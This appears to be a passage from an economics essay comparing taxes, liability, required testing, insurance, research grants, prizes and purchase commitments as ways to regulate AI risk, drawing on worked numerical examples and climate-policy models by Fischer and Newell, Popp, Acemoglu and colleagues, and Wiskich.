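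Suppose a buyer pays £60 for a licence that is worth £60 to them, and all the harm falls on other people. Society expects each licence to cause £100 of harm, so it expects to lose £40 on every sale. The developer expects the harm to be £20. Without a tax, it earns £60 on each licence, so it releases the system.

An ex-post tax is charged after harm occurs and equals the harm done; full legal liability works the same way. In the model, such a tax leads to the right decisions about testing and release when the developer and society hold the same beliefs. If the developer shared society's estimate of £100, it would expect to lose £40 on each licence and would withdraw the system. The optimistic developer expects to pay only £20 in tax and keep £40, so it releases the system. If society is right, the developer eventually pays an average of £100 a licence and regrets the release, but only after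 the harm has happened.

An ex-ante tax is a charge made before any harm occurs, based on expected harm. If the regulator charges £100 for every licence, the developer loses £40 on each sale whatever it believes, so it withdraws the system. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs here, and in the model it can always get the final release decision right by taxing away the whole price of a system it considers too harmful. The beliefs matter a little if the developer suffers part of the harm itself, because it underrates that part and the tax has to make up the difference. They matter much more for the size of the test.

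To see why, suppose that 1,600 people might use the system and that the true harm is either £20 or £180 a licence. Society considers the two equally likely, so its estimate is £100, while the developer is sure that the harm is £20. The chance that a test reveals the true harm is the square root of the share of people tested, so it is one in four for a test on 100 people and one in two for a test on 400. The two periods count equally.

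Each test licence costs society £40 on average. If the test shows that the harm is £20, releasing the system to everyone brings a gain of £40 a licence, or £64,000 in total. Society puts the probability of this result at one half, so the information is worth £32,000 to it. The best test has 100 people. It costs £4,000 and has a one in four chance of providing that information, so its expected benefit is £8,000.

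Now suppose the regulator levies ex-ante taxes. It charges £100 for each test licence and, after seeing the result, charges for the harm it then expects. The developer also loses £40 on each test licence, but it is sure that an informative test will open the whole market to it. It therefore values the information at the full £64,000 and tests the system on 400 people. By society's estimate, a test of that size costs £16,000 and is worth £16,000, so the net benefit of testing falls to zero.

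The regulator could bring this developer back to 100 people by raising the charge to £140 for each test licence. But a developer that shared society's fears would test only 25 people at that charge. The right charge therefore depends on what the developer believes, and the regulator can't find this out by asking, because an optimistic developer would pretend to be worried in order to pay £100 instead of £140. If the regulator must set a single rate, it can at best choose one that suits developers on average.

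### Required testing followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend replacing the tax with two decisions by the regulator. The regulator first either permits a full release or limits the developer to a test of a certain size. After the test, it either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. In the example, the regulator allows 100 test licences. The developer earns £60 on each and pays no tax, so it sells all 100. The regulator then approves the system if the test reveals a harm of £20, and otherwise orders its withdrawal.

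In the model, this policy reaches the social optimum whatever the developer believes. It also has precedents in practice. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try new financial products on limited numbers of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

The regulator no longer needs to know what the developer believes, but it still needs all the other information. To set the limit at 100 people, it had to know what a licence is worth, how much harm to expect and how much a test of each size would reveal.

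The comparison also favours approval partly because it considers only taxes that charge the same rate for every licence. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a discontinuous tax can achieve the same result as their regulation. Such a tax would be zero if the developer sold exactly 100 test licences, and at any other number it would take all the revenue and the profit the developer hoped to make later. In practice, this is a legal limit with a very large fine. The comparison therefore shows only that a flat charge per licence cannot do what a limit does.

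A more serious assumption is that the regulator's beliefs are correct. If the developer is right that the harm is £20, each licence benefits society by £40, and that benefit is lost if the regulator refuses approval. An ex-post tax would charge the developer £20 and let it go ahead. Taxing actual harm lets developers act on what they know, which is valuable if they understand their systems better than officials do. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that ex-post taxes perform well when developers are much better informed, disagreement is small and courts can enforce payment. They also mention a 2025 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which ex-ante taxes reach the best outcome. That model includes no private disagreement about the risk.

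Testing is useful only if the system can be withdrawn. If a release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is to allow systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. A developer that publishes an AI system's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies. The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a test on one sixteenth of the population does one sixteenth of the harm. That is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but not for a system that could help a single tester make a biological weapon. Finally, the model has only one developer, so no rival can gain customers during the test.

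The ranking of policies has also changed with the model. In an earlier paper with the same title, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) found that neither required testing nor regulatory approval was enough to reach the social optimum. Required testing combined with liability for the harm came close when tests were cheap, even if developers could not pay for all of the harm. The case for testing is the same in both papers, but whether liability should be replaced by approval or combined with testing depends on the model's assumptions about developers and their beliefs.

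### Harm greater than the company's assets

An ex-post tax assumes that the company can pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when it cannot in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on his decisions. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear power station. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a station that is not worth the risk and then spend too little on making it safe.

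A party that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p(x)*. If the accident does harm *h*, the socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. A party whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* can lose only *y*, so it minimises *x* + *p(x)y* and takes less care the smaller its assets are. Suppose an accident would do $1 million of harm and the party responsible has $100,000. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point prevents $1,000 of expected harm but saves the party only $100, so the party will not spend $500 on it.

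The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they were careless. Taking proper care then removes their liability instead of just making a payment less likely, so even people with modest assets may find it worthwhile. But careful people pay nothing for the harm they still cause, so too many of them may take up the dangerous activity.

A limit on what the developer can pay would change the result of the earlier AI example even if both sides agreed about the risk. Suppose both think the harm is equally likely to be £20 or £180 a licence, and the developer can pay no more than the £60 it received. It would then pay either £20 or £60, an average of £40. It therefore releases the system, expecting to earn £20 a licence, although the expected net loss to society is £40 a licence.

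An ex-ante tax largely avoids this difficulty because it charges for the expected harm every time, whether or not anything goes wrong. An activity with a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm has an expected harm of $10,000, which a party with $100,000 can afford. In the AI example, the regulator cannot collect £100 on a licence that sells for £60, but taking the whole £60 removes any profit from a full release. The tax does not correct the decision about testing, however, because a test now costs the developer nothing, so it will test on far too many people. Charging in advance also requires a government to estimate the probability of an accident, which a court that awards damages afterwards does not have to do.

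Compulsory liability insurance leaves that estimate to an insurer. Few parties without enough assets to cover the harm they might cause would buy full cover voluntarily. For the person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have to bear. If the law requires the insurance, his premium makes him pay for the expected harm, and he will give up the activity if it is not worth that much to him.

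The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on what the insurer can see. In Shavell's 1986 model, full compulsory cover leads to the right amount of care if the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium. If it cannot, the insured party takes no care. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that must insure against $1 billion of harm. Once insured, it might skip safety inspections that would not affect its premium, whereas without insurance it would risk losing its own $200 million. An insurer covering AI developers could check whether a developer had run a safety test, but would find it harder to tell whether the staff had taken a worrying result seriously.

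*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes another way insurance can reduce care. A person with $200,000 who causes $1 million of harm loses everything with or without a $500,000 policy. But a $30,000 premium leaves him only $170,000 to lose, so he is slightly less careful. Where insurers cannot observe care, requiring a minimum level of assets may be better than requiring insurance. An asset requirement keeps out the parties with the least to lose, but also some whose activity is worth more than the harm it does. Compulsory insurance has the same drawback if some people cannot afford the premium. Companies that can borrow against their future profits do not have this problem, so they should be required to insure fully whenever insurers can observe care.

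In that model, care makes accidents less likely but no less severe. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied the case in which care reduces the size of the harm instead. They found that the best policy can be to ban people who could not pay for the harm from taking part. AI developers can make accidents less likely, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and less severe, for instance by keeping the means to shut it down, so neither model settles how much a developer should have to own or insure.

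Insurance is also limited by insurers' assets and their willingness to sell it. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. A catastrophe large enough to bankrupt both the developer and the insurer would recreate Shavell's problem for the insurer, and after human extinction nobody would be left to make a claim. A premium that reflected the full expected harm could still discourage dangerous activity, but an insurer that can lose only its own assets has no reason to charge that much.

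Shavell's other remedies include making a parent company pay for its subsidiary's harm, threatening managers with prison, and setting safety rules directly. Parent liability helps only if the parent has enough assets. Safety rules work even on a company with no assets, if the regulator knows which precautions to require. But a company that only follows the rules pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may keep running a system that is not worth that risk.

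## What a public funder must know to buy the right research

A factory that pays a tax on its smoke will look for the cheapest way to make less of it, and the government doesn't need to know what that way is. But to award a research grant, officials have to choose a project before anyone knows whether it will work. The applicants usually know more about its prospects than the officials do, and they have every reason to apply. Carter and Plant, discussing development finance, warn that if governments offer firms subsidies, "they will all want one".

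### Research that would have happened anyway

Additionality is the research that happens only because of a subsidy. *Government Financing of R&D* (Lach, Neeman and Schankerman, 2021) models a government that cannot see how likely each project is to succeed, although the researchers and private investors can. Suppose a project costs £1 million. If it works, it earns its owner £4 million and is worth another £4 million to other people. Private investors will fund it if its chance of success is above 25%, while society gains from it if the chance is above 12.5%. The government should therefore pay only for projects whose chance of success is between those two figures, or "target the middle".

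Now suppose ten firms apply. Four have a 40% chance of success, three have a 20% chance and three have a 5% chance. If the government pays the full cost of all ten projects, it spends £10 million. The four best projects would have gone ahead anyway, so the £4 million spent on them is a transfer to their owners, not a loss to society. Each of the middle three brings an expected gain of £600,000 and each of the worst three an expected loss of £600,000, so these gains and losses cancel out. But if each pound of tax costs the economy an extra 20p, raising the £10 million leaves society £2 million worse off.

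A smaller grant would keep out the worst projects. A firm with a 20% chance expects to earn £800,000, so it needs only £200,000 more to break even, and a firm with a 5% chance would still lose money with that much help. The four best firms would collect it too, however. Meunier and Ponssard (2018), in *Why conditional subsidies for risky innovative green projects should be prefered*, considered making the payment depend on the result. In the example, the government can give the middle firms the same average help in three ways:

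| Payment | Average paid to a 20% project | Average paid to a 40% project |
|---|---|---|
| £200,000 whatever happens | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| £1 million if it succeeds | £200,000 | £400,000 |
| £250,000 if it fails | £200,000 | £150,000 |

Subsidizing projects only when they fail wastes the least money, because projects that would go ahead without a subsidy seldom fail. But it also gives researchers less reason to work hard. Meunier and Ponssard found that a government should reward failure if the only thing it cannot observe is a project's prospects, and reward success if the only thing it cannot observe is the firm's effort.

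Lach and colleagues propose a loan with a very high interest rate. In the example, the firm might put in £1,000 of its own, borrow the rest from the government, and keep only £8,000 of its £4 million if the project succeeds. The firm can expect to gain only if the chance of success is above one in eight. Firms with good prospects would rather go to private investors, who let them keep far more. Only the middle three apply, and on average the government gets back about £2.4 million of the £3 million it lends. The weakness is again effort, since a firm that keeps so little will not try very hard. If the government can't observe effort, it may have to charge less interest and ask the firm to put in more of its own money.

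A loan works only if the recipient earns money when its research succeeds. A laboratory that publishes a test for dangerous AI behaviour may earn nothing from it and so be unable to repay. Private investors are also less likely to have funded that research anyway. When a developer applies for money to make its product more reliable, it is harder to judge whether public money would pay for extra research, because the developer's customers already pay for some of that work.

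Tax credits have the same problem on a larger scale. If companies spend £100 million on research and a 20% credit leads them to spend £110 million, the government pays £22 million for £10 million of additional research. The United States offers a credit to companies that increase their research spending, but officials could apply such a rule perfectly only if they knew what each company would have spent without the credit. Officials don't have to guess what a company would have done otherwise in order to tax the harm it causes.

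### Relabelling

Relabelling means reporting ordinary spending as research, or one kind of research as another, to collect a subsidy. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (2001), the economist Michael Kremer discussed an American bill that would have raised the research tax credit from 20% to 30% for work on vaccines against diseases that kill more than a million people a year. He warned that companies might claim the higher rate for research with only an indirect connection to those diseases. Suppose a drug company spends $10 million on malaria and reports another $30 million of general immunology as malaria research. It collects an extra $3 million without doing any more work on malaria.

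Audits help if officials can recognise the false claims. If they catch one claim in ten, cheating stays profitable unless the company expects a penalty of more than nine times what it gained, or $27 million here. But the temptation grows with the rate of the credit. In the coal town, where a factory kept only a tenth of the value of its research, the right subsidy was 90%. At that rate, a factory that passed off £1 million of ordinary engineering as smoke research would collect £900,000. So the research that deserves the largest subsidy, because its benefits spread widely, is also the most profitable to fake.

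If the government offered a credit for AI safety research, many claims would be hard to call false. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it easier to sell and perhaps less dangerous. The developer could claim the whole cost in good faith, and an auditor couldn't determine whether the claim was valid while experts disagreed about what counts as safety research.

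### Backing the wrong line of research

Suppose two laboratories each want £1 million to solve the same problem, and a solution would be worth £10 million to the public. The first has a 30% chance of success and the second a 10% chance, but both tell the government that their chance is 50%. A funder who knew the true chances would choose the first and expect a gain of £2 million. A funder who picks at random can expect only £1 million, because backing the second laboratory breaks even on average.

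A funder without this knowledge does better to pay for both approaches. If they succeed or fail independently, there is a 37% chance that at least one succeeds, and the expected gain is £1.7 million. Funding several approaches therefore makes up for much of the missing knowledge, as long as there are few plausible ones and none does harm.

Kremer's main example of bad selection is the malaria vaccine programme that the US Agency for International Development ran in the 1980s. The first of its three teams produced a vaccine that protected two of nine volunteers, yet in 1984 the agency announced that a vaccine should be ready for use around the world within five years. Outside experts advised against giving more money to the second team, but the agency's project director told its procurement office that the experts had endorsed the work, and the agency made the grant. By 1986 the agency had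 spent more than $60 million with little progress, and the lead researchers of two teams were later indicted for theft. Kremer calls the case extreme and says that many grant programmes succeed. But he argues that researchers funded in advance have a reason to be too optimistic, and that public bodies find it hard to stop disappointing projects.

A prize can make the laboratories use what they know. If the government offers £5 million for a solution, the first laboratory expects to win £1.5 million on average and goes ahead, while the second expects £500,000 and stays out. The government doesn't need to know which laboratory was exaggerating, but it does need to know what a solution would look like.

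### When safer technology raises total harm

Research can also succeed and still do damage, if it makes a harmful activity more attractive as well as safer. Let *h* be the harm from each unit of the activity and *q* the number of units, so that total harm is *hq*. Suppose the research cuts *h* by a proportion *x* and increases *q* by a proportion *y*. Total harm becomes (1 − *x*)(1 + *y*)*hq*, which is larger than before if

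*y* > *x* / (1 − *x*)

For small changes, total harm rises if activity grows by a larger percentage than harm per unit falls. Activity has to grow by rather more than that when the changes are large. If the research makes each unit 10% safer, total harm rises once activity grows by more than about 11%, but if it halves the harm from each unit, activity has to more than double.

In the coal town, untaxed owners burn 100 tons, and each ton does £40 of harm. Suppose a new furnace cuts the harm per ton by a tenth, to £36, and also gets more heat from the coal, which makes every ton worth £20 more to the owners. They now burn 120 tons, and total harm rises from £4,000 to £4,320. The town is still better off before counting the cost of the research, because the owners gain £2,200. If each ton had originally done £400 of harm, the same furnace would have added £3,200 of harm for the same £2,200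 gain, leaving the town £1,000 worse off.

A tax equal to the harm prevents that outcome. Total harm may still rise under the tax, but only if the extra coal is worth more than the damage it does. When each ton does £400 of harm, the tax stops all coal burning with or without the new furnace, so the invention has no effect. A funder of research in an untaxed industry has to predict how much the activity will grow, a prediction that would matter much less under the tax.

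AI research often has both effects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that more intelligent systems may be more reliable but also more useful to malicious people and harder to control. It concludes that safety research must improve safety relative to general capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers report any gains in capability along with their safety results. Those figures would help a funder estimate *x*, but to estimate *y*, the funder would also need to know how much more people will use the improved system.

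The growth in use can be large. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites a study at Meta in which more efficient systems led the company to develop new uses for AI, so its total electricity demand for AI kept rising. That finding concerns energy, and the response may differ for other kinds of danger. Where people bear some of the risk themselves, greater safety alone may encourage them to take more risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes the classic example, Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that people drive more aggressively when seat belts protect them.

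*AI Safety* (2024) makes a stronger argument. It compares a safety measure for AI to chalk that helps a climber hold on for longer, so that she falls from a greater height. If a measure delays the first serious failure until the system is more powerful, the failure will be worse. The argument assumes that the failure will come eventually. If the measure also lowers the chance that the failure ever happens, the same arithmetic applies as for coal. Halving that chance reduces expected harm unless the failure becomes at least twice as bad.

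### Grants, credits, prizes and purchase commitments

Suppose a project falls $1 short of breaking even and has a one in ten chance of success. Ouellette (2014), in *Innovation Law Beyond IP*, explains that the government can close the gap with a $1 grant, a $1 tax credit or a $10 prize, and that a researcher who is indifferent to risk would value all three equally. In practice, the three differ in who needs what information and in who loses money if the research fails.

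| Instrument | Who chooses the project | What the government must know | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Government | Which proposals are promising and need the money | Government |
| Tax credit | Company | Which spending counts as the right research | Both, in proportion to the credit |
| Prize | Researchers | What result it wants and how much to offer | Researchers |
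| Purchase commitment | Researchers | What product it wants, at what price and in what quantity | Researchers |

Hemel and Ouellette (2013), in *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate*, favour grants where the government is good at judging projects, and tax credits where companies know more than officials but have trouble raising money. Kremer argues that grants suit basic research because academics with grants have career reasons to publish quickly, while prize competitors have reason to keep their results secret. Publication matters for AI safety research, which loses much of its value if rivals cannot use it.

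A prize has to be large enough to cover the cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) cites an industry estimate that fewer than one in five attempts to develop a drug succeeds, so a prize for a drug would have to be at least five times the average cost of an attempt. The government can't just take that cost from the researchers' accounts, which may include waste and overheads from other projects. A prize also doesn't guarantee that the best laboratory competes. If two laboratories could compete for a $100 prize, and the work would cost one $60 and the other $70, only one will find it worth entering, and it may be the more expensive one. A larger prize may attract both, and the funder would then pay for the same work twice.

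Shavell and Ypersele also see the government's need for information as a main difficulty with rewards, and suggest that the government might base rewards on sales. That would work badly for inventions that mainly protect people other than their buyers. A safety test that prevents a great deal of harm to strangers may have few buyers because the buyers get little of the benefit, so a reward based on sales would also be small.

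To award a prize, a funder must be able to say what would win it. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, recommend prizes where the buyer knows its needs but not the technology that would meet them. Kremer observes that nobody could have offered a prize for the Post-it Note, because nobody could have described it before it existed. A government could offer a prize for a method that detects hidden sabotage in a set of test models, but it could not yet write the rules of a prize for making advanced AI safe.

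An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if someone invents it. Kremer proposed such commitments for vaccines against malaria, tuberculosis and the strains of HIV common in Africa. He calculated roughly that a malaria vaccine would be a good use of health money at $41 a person, but that, judging from past experience, its developer would be lucky to get $2. This is partly because governments can wait until a company has paid for the research and then push the price down to the cost of manufacture. A company that expects this will not do the research. A binding promise removes that risk, and the public pays nothing if no vaccine appears. The commitment also ties payment to quality more closely than a cash prize does, since buyers can stop ordering a vaccine that turns out to have side effects.

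Five countries and the Gates Foundation tried the idea in 2007, pledging $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them. Suitable vaccines were already in late trials when the donors made the pledge, so the programme mainly tested whether a commitment could get companies to build enough factories. It is weaker evidence that a commitment can get companies to invent something nobody yet knows how to make.

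*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022) found that the best design differs markedly with the product's stage of development. For a product close to market, a plain subsidy for each dose is flawed because a single supplier can build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. The pneumococcus programme therefore gave each company a share of the money in proportion to the doses it promised to supply each year.

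### Is it enough that the research is worth its cost?

Defenders of research funding can reply that a funder needs less information than a tax authority, because it only has to know that the research is worth more than it costs. Suppose a £10 million project would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. It is worth funding if the catastrophe would do more than £100 billion of harm. If one official put the harm at £200 billion and another at £2 trillion, they would set taxes that differed tenfold, but both would approve the project. They could also choose between two projects aimed at the same catastrophe without estimating the harm, by comparing how much each project lowers the risk per pound spent.

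Kremer and colleagues reason this way about the pneumococcus programme. They admit that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, but at the initial prices the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for only $83, so the programme was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it brought the vaccine into use sooner. When the benefit is this much larger than the cost, paying too much is a small mistake. Kremer and colleagues calculated that offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 if the lower price created even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, though they say the 4% figure is sensitive to their assumptions.

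Unlike the vaccine's effectiveness, the effectiveness of research to prevent an AI catastrophe is unknown. If the £10 million project lowers the risk by one in 10 million instead of one in 10,000, the catastrophe would have to do £100 trillion of harm to justify it. The funder can do without an exact estimate of the damage only by relying on an estimate of effectiveness that may be a thousand times too high.

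The reply can fail if the research might increase the risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the project lowers the risk by one in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it raises it by two in 10,000, by helping developers build more dangerous systems. On average, the project raises the risk by one in 50,000. A higher estimate of the damage then makes the project look worse, so high stakes don't justify funding it.

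A funder in this position can pay to learn more before committing the full amount. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, which Maurer and Scotchmer describe, gave researchers up to $75,000 to explore an idea and then up to $500,000 to validate the better ones. If a £500,000 trial could reveal whether the AI project would raise or lower the risk, the funder would go ahead only if the trial showed that the project would lower it. The funder would spend £6.5 million on average, and the plan would be worthwhile if the catastrophe would do more than about £108 billion of harm. That result depends on a reliable trial, but a trial on today's models may miss a danger that appears only when developers apply the method to more capable ones.

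## Climate models that compare carbon taxes with research subsidies

Since the 1990s, several economists have compared a carbon tax with a research subsidy in the same model, using estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide, the cost of clean energy and the usual return on research. In most of these models, the tax alone does far better than the subsidy alone, and the two together do better still. The exceptions depend largely on how a model treats the rest of the economy.

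### Six ways to make the same cut in emissions

Fischer and Newell's model of American electricity generation has two stages. Research during the first stage, which lasts five years, makes renewable energy cheaper in the second, which lasts twenty. Coal, natural gas and renewable energy compete to supply power, while nuclear and hydroelectric output stay fixed. Renewable-energy producers keep half the value of what they learn, and fossil-fuel technology does not improve.

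The study starts with a price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide, which cuts emissions by 4.8%. It sets each of five other policies at the strength that produces the same cut, so all six have the same climate benefit and differ only in their costs.

| Policy | Strength needed | Cost relative to the carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Price on emissions | $7 a ton | 1.00 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | 765, later 743 tons per gigawatt-hour | 1.41 |
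| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour | 1.61 |
| Required share of renewable electricity | 6.0%, later 9.6% | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewable-energy research | 88% of research costs | 12.49 |

The carbon price costs the economy about $240 million a year, before counting any benefit to the climate. The research subsidy costs about $2.9 billion.

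The research subsidy does badly partly because it works slowly. Emissions fall by only 0.4% in the first five years, so almost the whole cut has to come later, and the cheap reductions available at the start are missed. The subsidy also gives nobody a reason to save power or switch from coal to gas. Electricity becomes 3% cheaper in the second stage, so customers use slightly more, whereas the carbon price makes them use about 1% less. The new renewable power displaces more gas than coal, which is the dirtier fuel.

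Renewable output therefore has to more than double, compared with a rise of a third under the carbon price. To make that happen without a tax, research has to lower the cost of renewable energy by an extra 25%, compared with 4% under the carbon price. Each further improvement is harder to find than the last, so research has to rise to about 41 times its usual level.

Fischer and Newell repeated the comparison under eleven other sets of assumptions, and the research subsidy came last every time. Its cost ranged from 3.49 to 44.46 times that of the carbon price. The ratio was lowest when producers could keep only a quarter of the value of their discoveries, and highest when research was less effective at lowering costs.

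These ratios are so high because the subsidy has to meet the whole emissions target. A 50% research subsidy, the rate that corrects for knowledge spillovers in this model, brings a net gain of about $200 million a year but cuts emissions by only 1.4%. Reaching the target requires raising the subsidy to 88%, which causes the losses.

The best policy combines the 50% research subsidy, a carbon price and a payment of 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for what producers learn from early use. This combination lowers the carbon price needed for the 4.8% cut in emissions from $7 to $4.50, and turns the annual cost of $240 million into a gain of $40 million. Most of the cut still comes from the carbon price.

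The model covers a small cut in emissions and gradual improvements to existing technology, and it leaves out breakthrough inventions. Fischer and Newell thought research policy would probably matter more for a deep cut over a longer period.

### The best tax and the best subsidy for the whole world

Popp's model extends DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, and covers 350 years. It includes the damage from warming, so Popp could look for the tax and the subsidy that do the most good instead of fixing the cut in emissions in advance.

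A carbon tax and research subsidies together raise the present value of the world's consumption by $2.43 trillion, in 1990 dollars. The tax alone raises it by $2.31 trillion, or 95% of that gain, and the subsidies alone raise it by $0.27 trillion, or 11%.

A subsidy that corrects only for spillovers raises research on carbon-free energy by about 50% in 2105, ten times the increase from the carbon tax. But the subsidy hardly changes emissions or temperature, because few users adopt the resulting technology while emissions are free. The tax raises the share of energy from carbon-free sources by about five percentage points, while the subsidy barely changes it.

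Energy research also competes with other research for scarce scientists. Popp assumes that half of new energy research displaces research on something else, and that losing a dollar of that other research does as much damage as losing four dollars of ordinary investment. A new dollar of energy research therefore costs society as much as two dollars of ordinary investment. If a government ignored this and subsidized energy research until its return was no higher than that of other investments, the economy would be worse off than with no policy.

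The best tax in Popp's model starts at about $10 per ton of carbon and cuts emissions by only 15% a century later. Popp also tested a much stricter policy that holds emissions at their 1995 level. Research subsidies lower the tax needed to meet that target by 14% in 2005 and 5% in 2025. They therefore make a strict target a little cheaper but do not replace the tax.

### Scientists who follow the more advanced technology

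In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues built their model around scientists' choice between improving clean technology and improving dirty technology, which neither of the two models above includes. Each scientist works in whichever sector offers more profit, which depends on three things. A more advanced technology gives scientists more to build on. A larger sector has more buyers for a better machine. A scarcer product sells at a higher price, which favours the less developed sector.

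When clean and dirty energy are good substitutes, the first two effects outweigh the third. Dirty energy starts ahead, so scientists work on it and it gets further ahead. Without any policy, its output keeps growing until the environment collapses.

How well the two kinds of energy replace each other depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 3, the lower of the two values in the paper's simulations, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty energy lowers its use by about 3% relative to clean energy. Suppose that research is equally likely to succeed in either sector. The profit from clean research, divided by the profit from dirty research, is then roughly

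(1 + *q*) × (1 + *τ*)³ × *r*^(4/3)

Here *r* is the productivity of clean technology divided by that of dirty technology, *q* is a subsidy on the profits from clean research, and *τ* is a tax on dirty energy as a share of its price.

If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. A subsidy of slightly more than 150% would make clean research more profitable. Scientists would then improve clean technology by about 2% a year while dirty technology stood still, and clean technology would catch up in about 35 years. Soon after that, the government could end the subsidy, because clean research would be more profitable even without it.

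A tax alone can also redirect the scientists to clean technology, but it has to be higher than the harm from dirty energy justifies. If the harm justifies a 10% tax, adding a research subsidy of about 90% is enough to attract them. Without the subsidy, the tax would have to be about 36%, and people would pay far more for energy now, mainly to change what scientists work on.

In the paper's simulations, relying on the tax alone costs between 1.02% and 3.15% of consumption, compared with using both the tax and the research subsidy. The cost is higher when clean and dirty energy are poorer substitutes, and when the future counts for less, because the high tax does most of its damage early on. In one case the tax has to start at 40 times its best level, though that level is very low. These figures are evidence against leaving out research subsidies, but they don't show that a subsidy is better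 than a tax, because Acemoglu and colleagues did not report the cost of relying on the subsidy alone.

A temporary subsidy is enough to prevent disaster only if the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. Between 1 and 1.5, the output of dirty energy keeps growing even after all the scientists have moved to clean technology, because better clean technology makes the economy richer and a richer economy uses more of both kinds of energy. Below 1, only an end to economic growth prevents disaster.

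Acemoglu and colleagues also considered research that makes existing machines cleaner instead of replacing them. Subsidies can still prevent disaster in that case, but they must be permanent, and growth is slower because scientists who reduce pollution are not raising productivity. AI safety research often looks more like this kind of research than like research on solar power. A better test for dangerous behaviour makes an AI model safer without giving customers a different product to buy, so researchers might leave the field once a temporary subsidy ended.

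Another weak point of the original model is that, under its best policy, every scientist can move to clean technology within five years. *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) makes scientists less likely to succeed just after they change fields, especially when many move at once. Even a small effect of this kind makes the original policy fail. The scientists stay where they are, dirty technology pulls further ahead, and disaster follows. A higher tax and a higher subsidy solve the problem, though the move then takes about 15 years. Nowzohour concludes that a government unsure of the size of this effect should err towards a policy that is too strict, because one that is slightly too weak still burdens the economy without preventing the disaster.

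### Why the models disagree

Wiskich, in *Essays on modelling the economics of energy and the climate*, tried to explain why economists rank the two instruments differently. He contrasts Fischer and Newell and a 2019 study by Hart, which found taxes far more important, with studies by Greaker and colleagues (2018) and Lemoine (2017), which found that subsidies do better. He also lists Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr (2016) and the 2012 paper among the studies that emphasise subsidies.

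Wiskich's main explanation is that many of these models contain only clean and dirty energy, as if energy were the whole economy. Suppose a high carbon tax wastes 2% of the energy sector's output. Society loses 2% of everything it produces if energy is the whole economy, but only 0.08% if energy is 4% of the economy, as Wiskich assumes. The damage from warming is the same in both cases, so a model without other sectors overstates the tax's cost relative to that damage by a factor of about 25.

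He tested this by running his own model with and without a sector outside energy. In each case, he measured how far society falls short of what it could achieve with both policies if it uses only the tax or only the subsidy. With the outside sector, the shortfall under the subsidy is 2.9 times the shortfall under the tax. Without that sector, it is only one twentieth as large, which reverses the ranking. This is strong evidence for his explanation, because nearly everything else in the model stays the same.

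Wiskich's main version also assumes, as do Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr, that a tenth of subsidy spending is wasted. With that waste included, the subsidy loses 3.3 times as much as the tax. Popp's figures imply a ratio of about 18 on a similar measure, since his subsidy falls $2.16 trillion short of the best policy and his tax only $0.12 trillion short. Fischer and Newell's ratio of 12.49 is a different measure, because they required the subsidy to cut emissions as much as the tax.

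Wiskich then changed his other assumptions one at a time.

| Version of the model | Loss from the subsidy alone, relative to the tax alone |
|---|---|
| Main version | 3.3 |
| Clean and dirty energy are poorer substitutes (elasticity of 1.5 instead of 3) | 8.4 |
| Clean-energy researchers learn more from other sectors | 7.3 |
| Energy is 5% of the economy instead of 4% | 1.9 |
| Governments use both instruments from 2050 | 1.9 |
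| The model gives less weight to gains in a richer future | 1.0 |

When clean energy is a poor substitute for dirty energy, making it cheaper displaces less dirty energy, so a government that cannot tax carbon has to accept more warming.

A high carbon tax lowers consumption immediately, while relying on research does harm later, through extra warming. Research therefore looks better in a model that gives the future less weight, or one in which governments adopt the tax in 2050, before most of that warming has happened. In Fischer and Newell's model, research also does better over a longer horizon, because society has more years to use the discoveries. When the second stage lasts 80 years instead of 20, the relative cost of the research subsidy falls from 12.49 to 7.95.

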